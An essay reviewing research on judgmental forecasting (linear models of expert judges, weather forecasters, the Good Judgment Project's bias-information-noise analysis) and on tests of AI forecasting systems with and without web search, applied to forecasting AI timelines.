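Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five rows, and equal weights beat them in all five. Consistency could still explain why the models beat the judges, because a random rule is applied consistently too. But the results make it doubtful that the models worked by capturing the judges' expertise. Dawes concluded that human judges were needed only to choose the variables.

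Equal weights even beat the fitted weights when there were too few students to estimate the weights reliably. AI forecasters have less data, with only 11 record-setting models in METR's January data, so they have little reason to trust finely tuned weights. But equal weighting works only if the forecaster knows whether each cue should raise or lower the estimate.

Researchers can also show the judge a formula's answer and let her adjust it, which is what many AI forecasters do with METR's trend line. In the few settings where researchers had tried this by 1993, the adjusted predictions were less accurate than the formula alone. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment on baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told participants, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those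 who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often, and neither group did as well on average as the rule. Unlike those participants, forecasters who adjust METR's trend don't know how reliable it is over the distance to a long-range milestone.

### Reading the radar and forecasting the storm

In most of these studies, participants received information about the patient or student as numbers, but a weather forecaster first has to interpret a radar image. *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) collects several experiments on research meteorologists, some of which separate this interpretation from the forecast.

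In one of these experiments, published in 1989, Thomas Stewart and colleagues gave meteorologists the same limited information for forecasting hail and left out the work of interpreting radar. A weighted sum of the cues reproduced the meteorologists' forecasts closely, and better than an expert system did. It also captured most of their skill. Specialists may therefore be doing little more than adding up cues, even in a complicated subject, though this design can't show how much accuracy they lose when interpreting radar.

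Two studies of microbursts came closer to separating the steps. A microburst is a sudden, violent downdraft that can crash a low-flying aircraft, and forecasters look for signs in a storm that one is coming, called precursors. In one study, the researchers supplied the precursor values, told the forecasters to treat them as perfectly reliable, and asked for the probability of a microburst. The forecasters agreed only modestly, and since they all had the same values, the disagreement came from how they integrated them. In the other study, forecasters watched storms develop as they would at work and had to judge the precursors themselves. They agreed even less about the probability, and hardly at all about the precursor they considered most important.

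A separate analysis traced much of the disagreement to how the forecasters inferred precursors from the radar. They perceived the basic radar features in much the same way but inferred different precursors from them, and they agreed less about precursors further removed from the raw data. AI evaluation involves a similar step when someone turns records of a model's attempts into a time horizon and has to decide, for example, how to count cheating.

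These results measure agreement, and people can agree on a wrong answer. The forecasters might have agreed just as well if the researchers had supplied false precursor values. By separating the steps, the experiments show where opinions diverge, but they don't measure how much forecast error each step causes.

### When the file gets longer

The microburst forecasters also received more information as each storm developed. Half of them gave more extreme probabilities as a result, and there were some signs that they agreed more. Greater confidence is appropriate if the new information is good. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students one man's case history in instalments and asked them the same questions about him after each. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Since Oskamp used only one case, the later instalments may have contained little relevant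 information, or the judges may have failed to use what was there.

Stewart's group also varied how much information weather forecasters received. Their 1992 study examined how better information affects the separate components of forecasting skill, and their 1993 Weather Information and Skill Experiment examined the effect of different levels of information. Both studies were about skill, and an AI forecaster needs to know whether more information would improve hers before she spends another month on research.

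An older comparison suggests that the month could be wasted. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their high school record. The counsellors had both, plus several other tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. According to Grove and Meehl, the counsellors predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. Adding the extra material to the equation would have shown whether it was worthless for predicting grades or the counsellors used it badly.

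In *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* (2015), Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues asked 92 record company managers in Germany and the United Kingdom to predict where new pop singles would enter the Top 100. The study covered 210 singles, and each manager made 40 forecasts, two to three weeks before the singles reached the charts. For some singles the managers had historical data, such as the chart positions of the artist's earlier releases, and for some they had contextual data, such as radio play, reviews and spending on promotion.

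The managers' forecasts were more accurate when they had more data. They missed by an average of 23.6 chart positions with neither kind of data, about the same as the best linear formula, and by 12.8 with both. The formula improved more, missing by 11.0 positions when it had both kinds. The managers' weighting of the cues differed most from the formula's when they had both, so the extra data seems to have made the cues harder to combine even as it improved the forecasts.

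The managers also noticed things that the linear formula missed. Their forecasts accounted for about 14% of the variation it left unexplained when the managers had no historical data, and 7% when they had some. Seifert and colleagues therefore recommend showing managers only the contextual data if a company plans to combine their forecasts with a formula's. The equivalent for AI would be to ask experts for dates based on chip supply, regulation and research progress, without showing them METR's chart, and then to average those dates with an extrapolation of the chart's trend.

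I wouldn't put much weight on that recommendation yet. In Seifert and colleagues' study, singles lacked historical data because the artist was new, not because of random assignment. The managers' forecasts for new artists were harder to predict than those for established artists even when the analysis left out the established artists' historical data, so the two groups differed in more than the missing data. The managers could also listen to 30 seconds of each song. Part of what looks like skill at combining cues may have been the ability to recognize a hit by ear, using evidence the formula didn't have.

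### From many cases to one milestone

Researchers could fit a formula to Goldberg's 861 patients because every patient had a diagnosis. A forecaster predicting when AI will do a year of software work unaided has no past cases to fit, because AI has not yet reached that milestone. The closest substitute is the time horizon of each new model. Before each release, researchers could give forecasters and a formula the same information, ask both to predict the new model's time horizon, and score them within months. If the formula won, that would show it predicts the next model well. It could still fail over five years if the milestone depends on something that hardly changes between releases, such as the electricity supply.

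The forecasters in these studies also differed in how quickly they learned whether they were right. Record managers find out within weeks, while clinicians may never find out because few check on their patients years later. Someone forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2035 is closer to the clinicians. Grove and Meehl found that experience and training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did compared with formulas, so a long career in AI is weak evidence that someone weighs the facts well.

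A bigger obstacle is that AI forecasters disagree about which way some cues point. Dawes's equal weights worked because everyone knew the direction of each cue. A student with better test scores, for example, is more likely to do well, whatever the rest of her file contains. Fast revenue growth, by contrast, points to an earlier date if models have become more useful, but to a later one if it came from moving computers out of training. If a forecaster gives such a cue the wrong sign, applying her rule consistently will repeat the error in every forecast.

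Critics often object that formulas don't adjust when the world changes. Dawes and colleagues reply that an analyst can add a variable marking the date of a suspected change and test whether the prediction improves. METR's separate fit for models since 2024 serves a similar purpose. But the test needs several cases from after the change. If AI systems took over most AI research next year, the milestone might arrive before enough new models existed to fit a new trend.

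Goldberg's method may be the easiest to apply to AI timelines, because it doesn't require known outcomes. A researcher could write 40 invented evidence files that vary the current time horizon, the doubling time, the growth of compute and the gap between benchmarks and real work, then ask a forecaster for a date from each file and fit a regression to the answers. Repeating a few files would show how consistent the forecaster is. In the sample where Goldberg's psychologists were most accurate, a model fitted to only 33 profiles with 11 scores each was still more accurate than the psychologist it modeled 62% of the time on the remaining cases. Forty files with four variables might therefore be enough.

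The regression could then produce a more consistent date from the real file, but no one could check for years whether that date was more accurate. The regression would also reproduce any mistake the forecaster consistently makes, such as misreading what a time horizon measures.

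## Forecasting tournaments and the bias, information and noise model

People in a forecasting tournament find their own evidence, turn it into probabilities and get a score once the outcome is known. The organisers usually have only the probabilities and the outcomes, so they can't give everyone the same evidence or rerun one stage of a forecast. The *BIN model* (bias, information and noise) is a statistical method that uses those probabilities and outcomes to work out why some groups forecast better than others.

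### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the research branch of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people took part through the Good Judgment Project, the winning team. One question, opened on 1 September 2011, asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year (it didn't). Other questions concerned bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. Forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time while a question was open, and they knew that Brier scores would measure their accuracy.

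The project was also an experiment in which the organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team that debated its members' forecasts. They also randomly chose who took a tutorial in probability, which taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. At the end of each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2% *superforecasters* and invited them to work together the next year. Comparisons between superforecasters and other participants are not randomised, because the superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy.

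Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used these data in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) to study how training, teamwork and selection improved forecasts. They kept the yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days and rescored them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The status quo changed in about 19% of the questions.

### Bias, information and noise in a coin game

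Satopää and colleagues introduce the three components with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. If the forecaster knows nothing about the results, she should say 25%.

Suppose she sees the first toss and forecasts 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her average forecast is still 25%, but her forecasts now vary, with a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, which is her *information*, is also 0.0625, so all of the variation is related to the outcome.

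A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time has a *bias*. If she sees neither toss, she says 36% (0.6 × 0.6) in every round.

To create *noise*, the researcher shows the forecaster two tosses, one of which comes from an unrelated coin. She doesn't realise this, so she says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her average forecast is 25%, so she has no bias. The variance of her forecasts is now 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, because she has seen only one relevant toss. The noise is the variance minus the covariance, which is 0.125.

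The irrelevant toss makes her forecasts worse. Her expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for a forecaster who saw only the relevant toss. She would have done better with no evidence at all, since always saying 25% would score 0.1875.

### The model for real events

For real events, the BIN model uses a hidden quantity, Z\*, which is the sum of everything, past and future, that makes the event more or less likely. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the situation is Z, the sum of the signals she has picked up, some of which may be irrelevant. Both quantities follow normal distributions, and Z\* has a variance of 1. The components are:

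bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

information = Cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

Information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything that will decide the outcome. Her stated probability is

p = Φ(Z ÷ √(1 − information))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The model measures bias and noise on this unlimited scale because they get in each other's way between 0 and 1. For example, a forecaster whose bias pushes all her probabilities close to 1 has little room left for them to vary.

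Unlike the lens model, the BIN model doesn't require a record of the cues each forecaster used. But it needs many questions, because a single wrong forecast could come from bias, noise or bad luck. It also gives one set of estimates for a whole group, so individual forecasters can't use it to learn what to work on.

### What made the forecasts better

The table shows results from forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Each percentage shows how much one component (bias, information or noise) contributed to the better group's lower expected Brier score, as a share of the comparison group's expected score. Satopää and colleagues calculated these contributions with Shapley values.

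| Comparison | Brier score | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals to trained individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals to trained teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams to superforecaster teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Untrained individuals to superforecaster teams | 0.19 to 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

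(Untrained individuals have two different scores because the comparisons use different sets of questions.)

The organisers designed the tutorial to reduce biases, such as neglecting how often similar events had happened, but trained and untrained individuals differed clearly only in noise (0.70 and 0.91). Their bias was almost the same (0.45 and 0.46), and their information was the same (0.34). Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers, for instance by teaching them that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means only 9 to 1. If so, some of the improvement was in elicitation, and the trained forecasters may have gathered and weighed evidence much as before.

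The bias that training failed to remove was large. By these estimates, an untrained forecaster typically put the probability of change at about 30%, but would have put it at about 14% without the bias.

Teamwork did reduce bias, perhaps because the organisers had warned teams about groupthink and told them to argue with one another. The evidence that superforecasters were less biased is weaker. Their estimated bias was close to zero (−0.09, against 0.22 for trained teams), but the probability that they were less biased was only 73%, so the 10.0% in the table is uncertain. Satopää and colleagues were almost certain that superforecasters had less noise (0.28 against 0.65) and more information (0.60 against 0.44). These results suggest that superforecasters owed their success more to discipline than to spotting subtle clues that others missed, the skill earlier work had credited them with.

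The model also estimates how much the comparison group's Brier score would fall if each source of error were removed entirely. Across the comparisons, eliminating noise would cut the score by 49% to 56%, eliminating bias by 17% to 35%, and having full information by 15% to 27%. No amount of research could provide full information, because it includes events that haven't happened yet.

These percentages depend on how well the model fits. Putting the published estimates into its formula gives expected Brier scores of about 0.20 for trained teams and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.14 and 0.08. The model gets the gap between the groups about right but underestimates the accuracy of both. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term could also include systematic effects that the model leaves out.

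### Errors the forecaster doesn't know about

Estimating bias and noise from forecasts requires an assumption about what the forecaster knows. Suppose she has information of 0.44 and noise of 0.65, the estimates for trained teams. If she knew how noisy her readings were, she would pull her forecasts towards the base rate to compensate. Even with unlimited data, her forecasts would then be indistinguishable from those of someone with no noise and information of 0.44² ÷ (0.44 + 0.65), or about 0.18.

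Satopää and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise. They argue that the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, so forecasters trying to score well would already have removed any errors they knew about.

But a forecaster who suspects that her readings of the evidence are noisy may hedge a little. The model would then estimate less noise and less information for her, even though she had read the evidence in the same way. Hedging alone is unlikely to explain the effect of training, because it would have lowered the information estimate too.

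Forecasters may also care more about winning than about their expected score. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams toward underestimating change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were cutting their probabilities to zero to climb the rankings. If an event has a 5% chance, reporting 0.5% instead lowers the score from 0.0025 to 0.000025 in the 95% of cases where the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who does this is knowingly distorting her probabilities, which violates the assumption.

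Satopää and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with known true values, where the typical error in the estimates was always below 0.14 and mostly well below 0.05. The estimates stayed reasonably accurate when the simulated data had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, or when outcomes were moderately related to one another. On the real data, versions of the model without bias or without noise predicted less well. Most of these checks concern the statistical assumptions, though, and don't show whether real forecasters are unaware of their errors.

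A pilot experiment with people came closer. Participants predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side chooses whether to cooperate. One group saw about twice as many past rounds as the others. For a second group, the researchers changed a few moves at random, and for a third, they changed moves only from cooperation to defection. The BIN estimates reflected the added information, noise and bias.

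### Why the components are not the two stages

In the BIN model, noise can come from gathering evidence as well as from integrating it, so an evaluator can't treat information as the score for gathering and bias and noise as the scores for integration. In the coin game, the forecaster who saw an irrelevant toss had an expected score of 0.25. An evaluator could lower that to 0.125 either by removing the toss from her evidence file, which repairs her gathering, or by teaching her to ignore it, which repairs her integration. The BIN model records this problem once, as noise. Under the substitution test, her gathering error and her integration error are each 0.125, although the two repairs together would improve her score by only 0.125.

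Information also depends on both gathering evidence and integrating it. A forecaster who never saw the first toss would say 25% in every round, and so would one who saw it but didn't realise it mattered. Both have zero information, but only the first needs more evidence.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, noise came from errors in the evidence file. Goldberg's psychologists had accurate test scores but rated them inconsistently, which would also count as noise. Bias could likewise come from reading one-sided sources or from overrating the chance of change after reading balanced ones. So although noise was the largest source of error in the tournament, a forecaster can't tell from that whether to improve her research or her reasoning.

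### What happens when forecasts are combined

Averaging many people's forecasts usually makes them more accurate. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, uses the BIN model to study why. For untrained individuals in the Good Judgment Project, a simple average reduced noise, which lowered the expected Brier score by 0.07. It also increased bias and lost some information, which together raised the score by 0.02, so the net improvement was about 0.05.

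The extra bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the right answer is 98%, an error can raise a forecast by at most two points but lower it by much more, so the average forecast ends up too close to 50%. Averaging on the normal scale and converting back to a probability nearly eliminates this problem. For example, the simple average of 99% and 80% is 89.5%, while averaging on the normal scale gives about 94%.

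Neither kind of average can combine what different people know. Suppose one forecaster in the coin game sees the first toss, another sees the second, and both tosses are heads. Each gives two heads a 50% chance, so their average is also 50%, but their combined evidence makes two heads certain. If both had seen the same toss, 50% would be correct. An aggregator that receives only the two forecasts can't distinguish these cases.

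Satopää's regularised Bayesian aggregator estimates how much of the disagreement between forecasters is noise and how much comes from different evidence. It usually moves the combined forecast further from 50% than an average would. Overall, it improved accuracy more than any averaging method did. About half of the improvement came from reducing noise, and the rest came from reducing bias and increasing information. With only five forecasts, it did about as well as the best averaging method. But when nearly all the forecasters were teammates who had already shared what they knew, averaging on the normal scale did better. Their remaining disagreement was probably almost all noise, and the Bayesian method treated some of it as information.

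Some weeks before a question was settled, the Bayesian method gained more from reducing bias than from pooling information. Pooling information became more valuable closer to the settlement date, as news appeared and some forecasters followed it more carefully than others. Prediction markets, in which forecasters bet against one another, also improved all three components.

### What forecasters wrote down

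Many Good Judgment forecasters wrote short explanations of their reasoning, which are more direct evidence of how they worked. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 of these explanations in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They had GPT-4o, a language model, score each one on 60 patterns of reasoning, from 0 for no evidence to 2 for clear evidence. They then combined the pattern scores into a single score, using a regression that gives weak predictors a weight of zero.

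For individual forecasts, Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy against the median of up to 11 recent forecasts on the same question. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with this measure, compared with 0.06 for older methods of text analysis. It correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season, compared with 0.39 for the older methods.

One group of patterns covered how forecasters used sources, and another, called "integrative reasoning and cognitive framing", covered how they put their arguments together. The table shows the main patterns from both groups and two others relevant to integration. A positive weight means the pattern was associated with greater accuracy. The two columns use different accuracy measures, so the sizes of the weights can't be compared between columns.

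| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily accessible news or data | A source likely to be on the first page of search results | 0 | 0 |
| Remote news or data | A source that takes more advanced searching to find | 0 | 0 |
| Source at face value | Use of a source without questioning it | 0 | 0 |
| Source credibility | Analysis of how reliable a source is | Too rare to test | Too rare to test |
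| Agreement with a teammate | Endorsement of a teammate's point | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Dialectical reasoning | Factors that point to different conclusions | 0 | 0 |
| Elaborative reasoning | Several factors that point to the same conclusion | −0.001 | 0 |
| Concrete reasoning | How events would unfold in this situation | 0.003 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | Broader goals and reasons, away from the particulars | −0.003 | −0.010 |
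| Statistical reasoning | Use of past cases or data | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Forecast matches explanation | A probability that fits the stated reasons and doubts | 0.023 | 0.046 |

The best predictor was whether the probability matched the explanation. A mismatch could arise at the end of integration or in elicitation, when a forecaster with sound reasons writes down the wrong number. Among the warning signs, extreme confidence had the largest negative weight for single forecasts (−0.019), and oversimplification had the largest for forecasters (−0.036). Forecasters who ignored past cases also did worse.

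Some of the patterns for outside sources were associated with better accuracy when Karvetski and colleagues looked at them one at a time, as was relying on verifiable facts. The sourcing patterns got zero weight in the combined score because they added nothing once the other patterns were included, so the zero weight doesn't mean that research is useless. The study also can't show whether checking a source's reliability helps, because fewer than 1% of the explanations did so.

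GPT-4o's scores depended heavily on whether it scored all 60 patterns together or each one separately. When it scored them separately, its scores indicated clear evidence of a mismatch between forecast and explanation in 497 of 500 cases. The scores agreed much better across other changes to the prompt, and the results held up on new data. In a later study, the combined score had correlations of 0.16 and 0.46 with accuracy without retraining. That study's questions were settled in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

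In the tournament, forecasters gave longer explanations higher ratings, although length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. The correlation between their ratings and accuracy was only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the combined score on the same explanations. In the later study, however, human ratings did slightly better than the combined score on single forecasts.

The explanations are also weak evidence about the two stages. Half of them had 35 words or fewer, which leaves little room to list everything a forecaster read, and some people may have written their reasons after choosing a number. The correlations also don't show that adopting a pattern would improve anyone's accuracy. The organisers assigned the tutorial at random, so it provides a partial test. Trained newcomers used more statistical reasoning and more facts, but their improvement in accuracy was not statistically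 significant in this sample of 413 people.

### From 180 days to an AI timeline

The BIN results come from yes-or-no questions that were open for at most six months, and the main estimates use forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. A timeline estimate may cover ten years or more, and much of what will decide the date hasn't happened yet, so even a perfect researcher would have far less information. Satopää and colleagues repeated their analysis for each of the last 60 days before an answer and found that the balance between bias, information and noise shifted even within two months, but the data don't show what that balance would be over a decade.

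The direction of the bias may not carry over to AI either. Most groups in the tournament overestimated change, while several AI forecasters have recently underestimated it. The status quo is also ambiguous for AI, since "no change" in METR's time horizon could mean that the horizon stays where it is or that it keeps doubling at the same rate.

An AI tournament with six-month questions could produce its own BIN estimates, but it would need many unrelated questions. The comparisons in the Good Judgment Project used between 87 and 191 questions, on subjects so varied that the average correlation between forecasts on different questions was only 0.12. But fifty questions about whether AI will pass different benchmarks by June might all depend on the same two model releases.

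Such a tournament could still help forecasters learn to give consistent probabilities, which might make their long-range estimates less noisy. It would be less useful for finding a shared bias about the milestone. If everyone underestimates the time horizon that a job requires, they could all forecast the next model's horizon accurately and never discover the mistake, and averaging their dates wouldn't reveal it either.

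## Tests of AI forecasting systems with and without search

Unlike a person, a language model starts each run with no memory of the last one, so a researcher can give it the same question with search off, with search on, or with a fixed set of documents, and compare the scores. These comparisons, called *ablations*, come close to the substitution test because the forecaster stays the same while the evidence changes.

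Comparing forecasts made with and without search only roughly separates gathering evidence from integrating it. With search off, a model still has everything it learned before its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. With search on, it writes its own queries and chooses which pages to open, so two models with the same search tool can end up with different evidence. To compare how two models weigh the same facts, a researcher has to give both a fixed set of documents.

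### From a question to a probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system first gives a question to ten copies of a language model, which work separately. Each copy searches for news, using what it finds to choose its next query, and then gives a probability with its reasons.

A supervisor, which is another copy of the model, then reads all ten explanations and looks for disagreements, such as different figures for how often similar events have happened. It runs more searches to settle them and proposes a revised probability. The system uses the revision only if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise averages the ten forecasts.

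The last step, *Platt scaling*, moves the result away from 50%:

log(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the forecast before the adjustment and p′ is the forecast after it. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 85% becomes 95%. Alur and colleagues added this step because language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, for example about 60% when 85% would be right.

The table shows how parts of the system changed its Brier score on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions.

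| Change to the system | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Search switched on | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Ten forecasts averaged instead of one used | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Average replaced by a supervisor that can't search | 0.1140 | 0.1168 |
| Average replaced by a supervisor that can search | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Average adjusted by Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Platt scaling, which adds no evidence, improved the score by 0.0064, about 70% as much as search did. The model had found useful facts but had too little confidence in them. When the supervisor could only reread the ten forecasts, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

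The full system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster forecast, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106.

### What search adds

The benefit of search depends on how the system searches. When Alur and colleagues used the weaker of two search services and limited the model to three queries written in advance, its score was 0.1217, barely better than with no search. Letting the model choose each query after reading the previous results improved the score to 0.1182. This may partly explain why earlier researchers found no benefit from search.

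The effect was much larger on 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system forecast them in August 2025. It scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. One likely reason is that the model's knowledge was out of date. OpenAI's o3, the best off-the-shelf model in the ForecastBench tests, has a training cutoff of May 2024, about two months before the first ForecastBench questions but more than a year before the live markets. These markets also closed within days, so recent news probably mattered more than usual.

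Giving a model the market price comes closer to testing it on a fixed set of evidence. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from markets, the model scored 0.116 without search and 0.103 when the researchers told it the market price (lower is better). The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. In the baseball experiment, people who adjusted a reliable rule also did worse than they would have by following it.

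*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports a similar comparison on newer models. Its benchmark, FABench, has 287 yes-or-no questions in nine fields, and about half are on finance and economics. One question was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. Language models wrote 254 of the questions, and the other 33 came from the prediction market Polymarket. Forecasts could use only information published before 1 July 2026, and the median question deadline was 62 days after that date.

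Eight models answered the questions under four conditions: with no search, with an archive of 20 million news pages and some Wikipedia articles, with a web search screened to remove later information, and with both. When search was available, they could make up to 100 searches and page reads per question. Wang and colleagues report rescaled scores, which the table converts back to Brier scores.

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both | Pages read per question (both) |
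|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.192 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 4.0 |
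| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 | 0.6 |

(Some scores leave out a few questions, mostly political ones that the GPT-6 models declined to answer.)

Search improved every model in every condition. Without search, all eight models did worse than the market price on the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract. With both sources, six did about as well as the price. Two other models, which their developers had trained to give calibrated probabilities, couldn't search and scored 0.245 and 0.260, about the same as always forecasting 50%.

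Across eight models, those that read more pages tended to gain more from search (a rank correlation of 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained little. The models chose how much to read, so this correlation doesn't show that making Claude read more would help.

Searching both the archive and the web was no better than searching one of them. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish the combined condition from either source alone for any individual model. The two sources may contain much the same information, but the design also limited what a second source could add, because each combined search returned half its results from each source.

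On an earlier set of 232 questions, dated March 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse with search. Its score went from 0.211 without search to 0.225 with the archive and 0.216 with the web. The limit of 20 searches and page reads was lower than in the later test, which could explain the different results, as could the questions.

### Later information in old pages

FABench and most of the AIA tests are *backtests*, which use questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Leakage* occurs when the system sees information from after its forecast date. For example, a system forecasting as of July 2024 whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article that gives the December price.

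Limiting a search by date doesn't reliably keep out later information, because publishers update old pages and display new headlines beside them. METR, for example, adds new models to its time horizon chart on the same page. A search engine's rankings can also leak information if later events have made an old page more prominent.

Leakage improves only the scores of runs with search, so it makes evidence gathering look more valuable than it is. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. They used a language model to flag leaks, and it missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a sample they checked by hand. When they cautiously replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. The live markets are stronger evidence that search helps, because nobody knew the answers when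 the forecasts were made.

In FABench, the archive holds only pages saved before 1 July, so it can't leak later information. For web pages, Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the text was available before that date, without showing it the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of the pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 that should not have passed. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from using both sources, so leakage probably explains at most a fifth of it.

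Knowing the outcomes can also influence which questions people write, since they may prefer surprising cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the writers of some FABench questions could see the outcomes.

### Evidence that misled the models

To see where search helped, Wang and colleagues averaged the eight models' Brier scores on each question and compared the average with 0.25, the score for saying 50%. Without search, the average was worse than 0.25 on 117 questions. Search improved it to 0.25 or better on 41 of these but not on the other 76. Search also made the average worse than 0.25 on 11 questions where it had been better.

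A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% on every question will be on the wrong side of 50% for 30% of them, or about 86 of 287, so these counts don't mean that the models reasoned badly 87 times. The research records are more informative, although Wang and colleagues traced only eight questions.

One traced question was whether South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave a 60% to 83% chance that the bank would hold. With search, they found a split vote, hints from the governor and rising inflation, and none put the chance above 30%. The bank raised the rate. Without search, the models had lacked evidence that they used well once they found it.

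On another question, the models found the right evidence but gave it too little weight. The question was whether Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight planned by India's space agency, would launch by 15 September. With web search alone, four models put the chance at 50% to 75%. Two of them cited a launch window reported on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The flight didn't launch in time. With only the archive, which didn't contain the social media report, no model went above 40%. Removing a bad source therefore reduced an error that better weighting could also have fixed, as with the irrelevant toss in the coin game.

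The models also applied a correct fact to the wrong case. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin showing Donald Trump by mid-September, they found that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied that timeline to every Trump coin. The Mint released a $1 coin on a fast track it hadn't announced. Better weighting would have made the models less confident, but information about the fast track might not have been available to them.

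Sometimes the public record was wrong. Industry forecasts put the opening weekend of Disney's live-action *Moana* well above $56.6 million, and the models gave at least a 72% chance that it would pass that figure. It made $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Some models had found more pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes. More searching would mostly have turned up the same consensus, and a high probability may have been reasonable given the evidence available.

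### Building the model before searching

The systems described so far search first and then interpret the evidence. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested a system called AuditForecast that chooses a quantitative model for the question before it searches. For a question about a share price, this model is usually a probability distribution based on the current price and how much the price tends to move. AuditForecast then searches for the numbers the model needs and calculates a base probability.

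Next, it looks for relevant facts that the quantitative model leaves out, such as a ceasefire that might lift the whole market. It checks that these facts don't repeat one another and gives each a multiplier for the odds:

final odds = base odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

Suppose the base probability is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If one fact doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8, the final odds are 0.4, or a probability of about 29%.

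Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events, comparing building the quantitative model first with searching first. Building the model first gave a Brier score of 0.0802 with an average of 11.7 searches per event, while searching first gave 0.0882 with an average of 23.9. Both scores are for the base probability, before the adjustments for other facts.

The result suggests that gathering depends on integration, because the choice of model determines which facts the system looks for. A better integration method could therefore improve a forecast partly by producing a better evidence file, and a test with a fixed file would not measure that improvement. If a forecaster starts with the time horizon formula to estimate when AI will do a month of software work, she knows to look for the current horizon, the doubling time and the horizon the job requires, but she may overlook anything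 the formula leaves out, such as a pause in training.

However, 37 events are too few to establish that the order matters. The 0.008 difference in average score adds up to only 0.296 across all the events. A single event could produce that difference if one version gave it a 90% chance, the other gave it 72%, and it didn't happen. If the two versions' scores on an event typically differ by about 0.1, distinguishing a gap this small from chance would take around 600 independent events.

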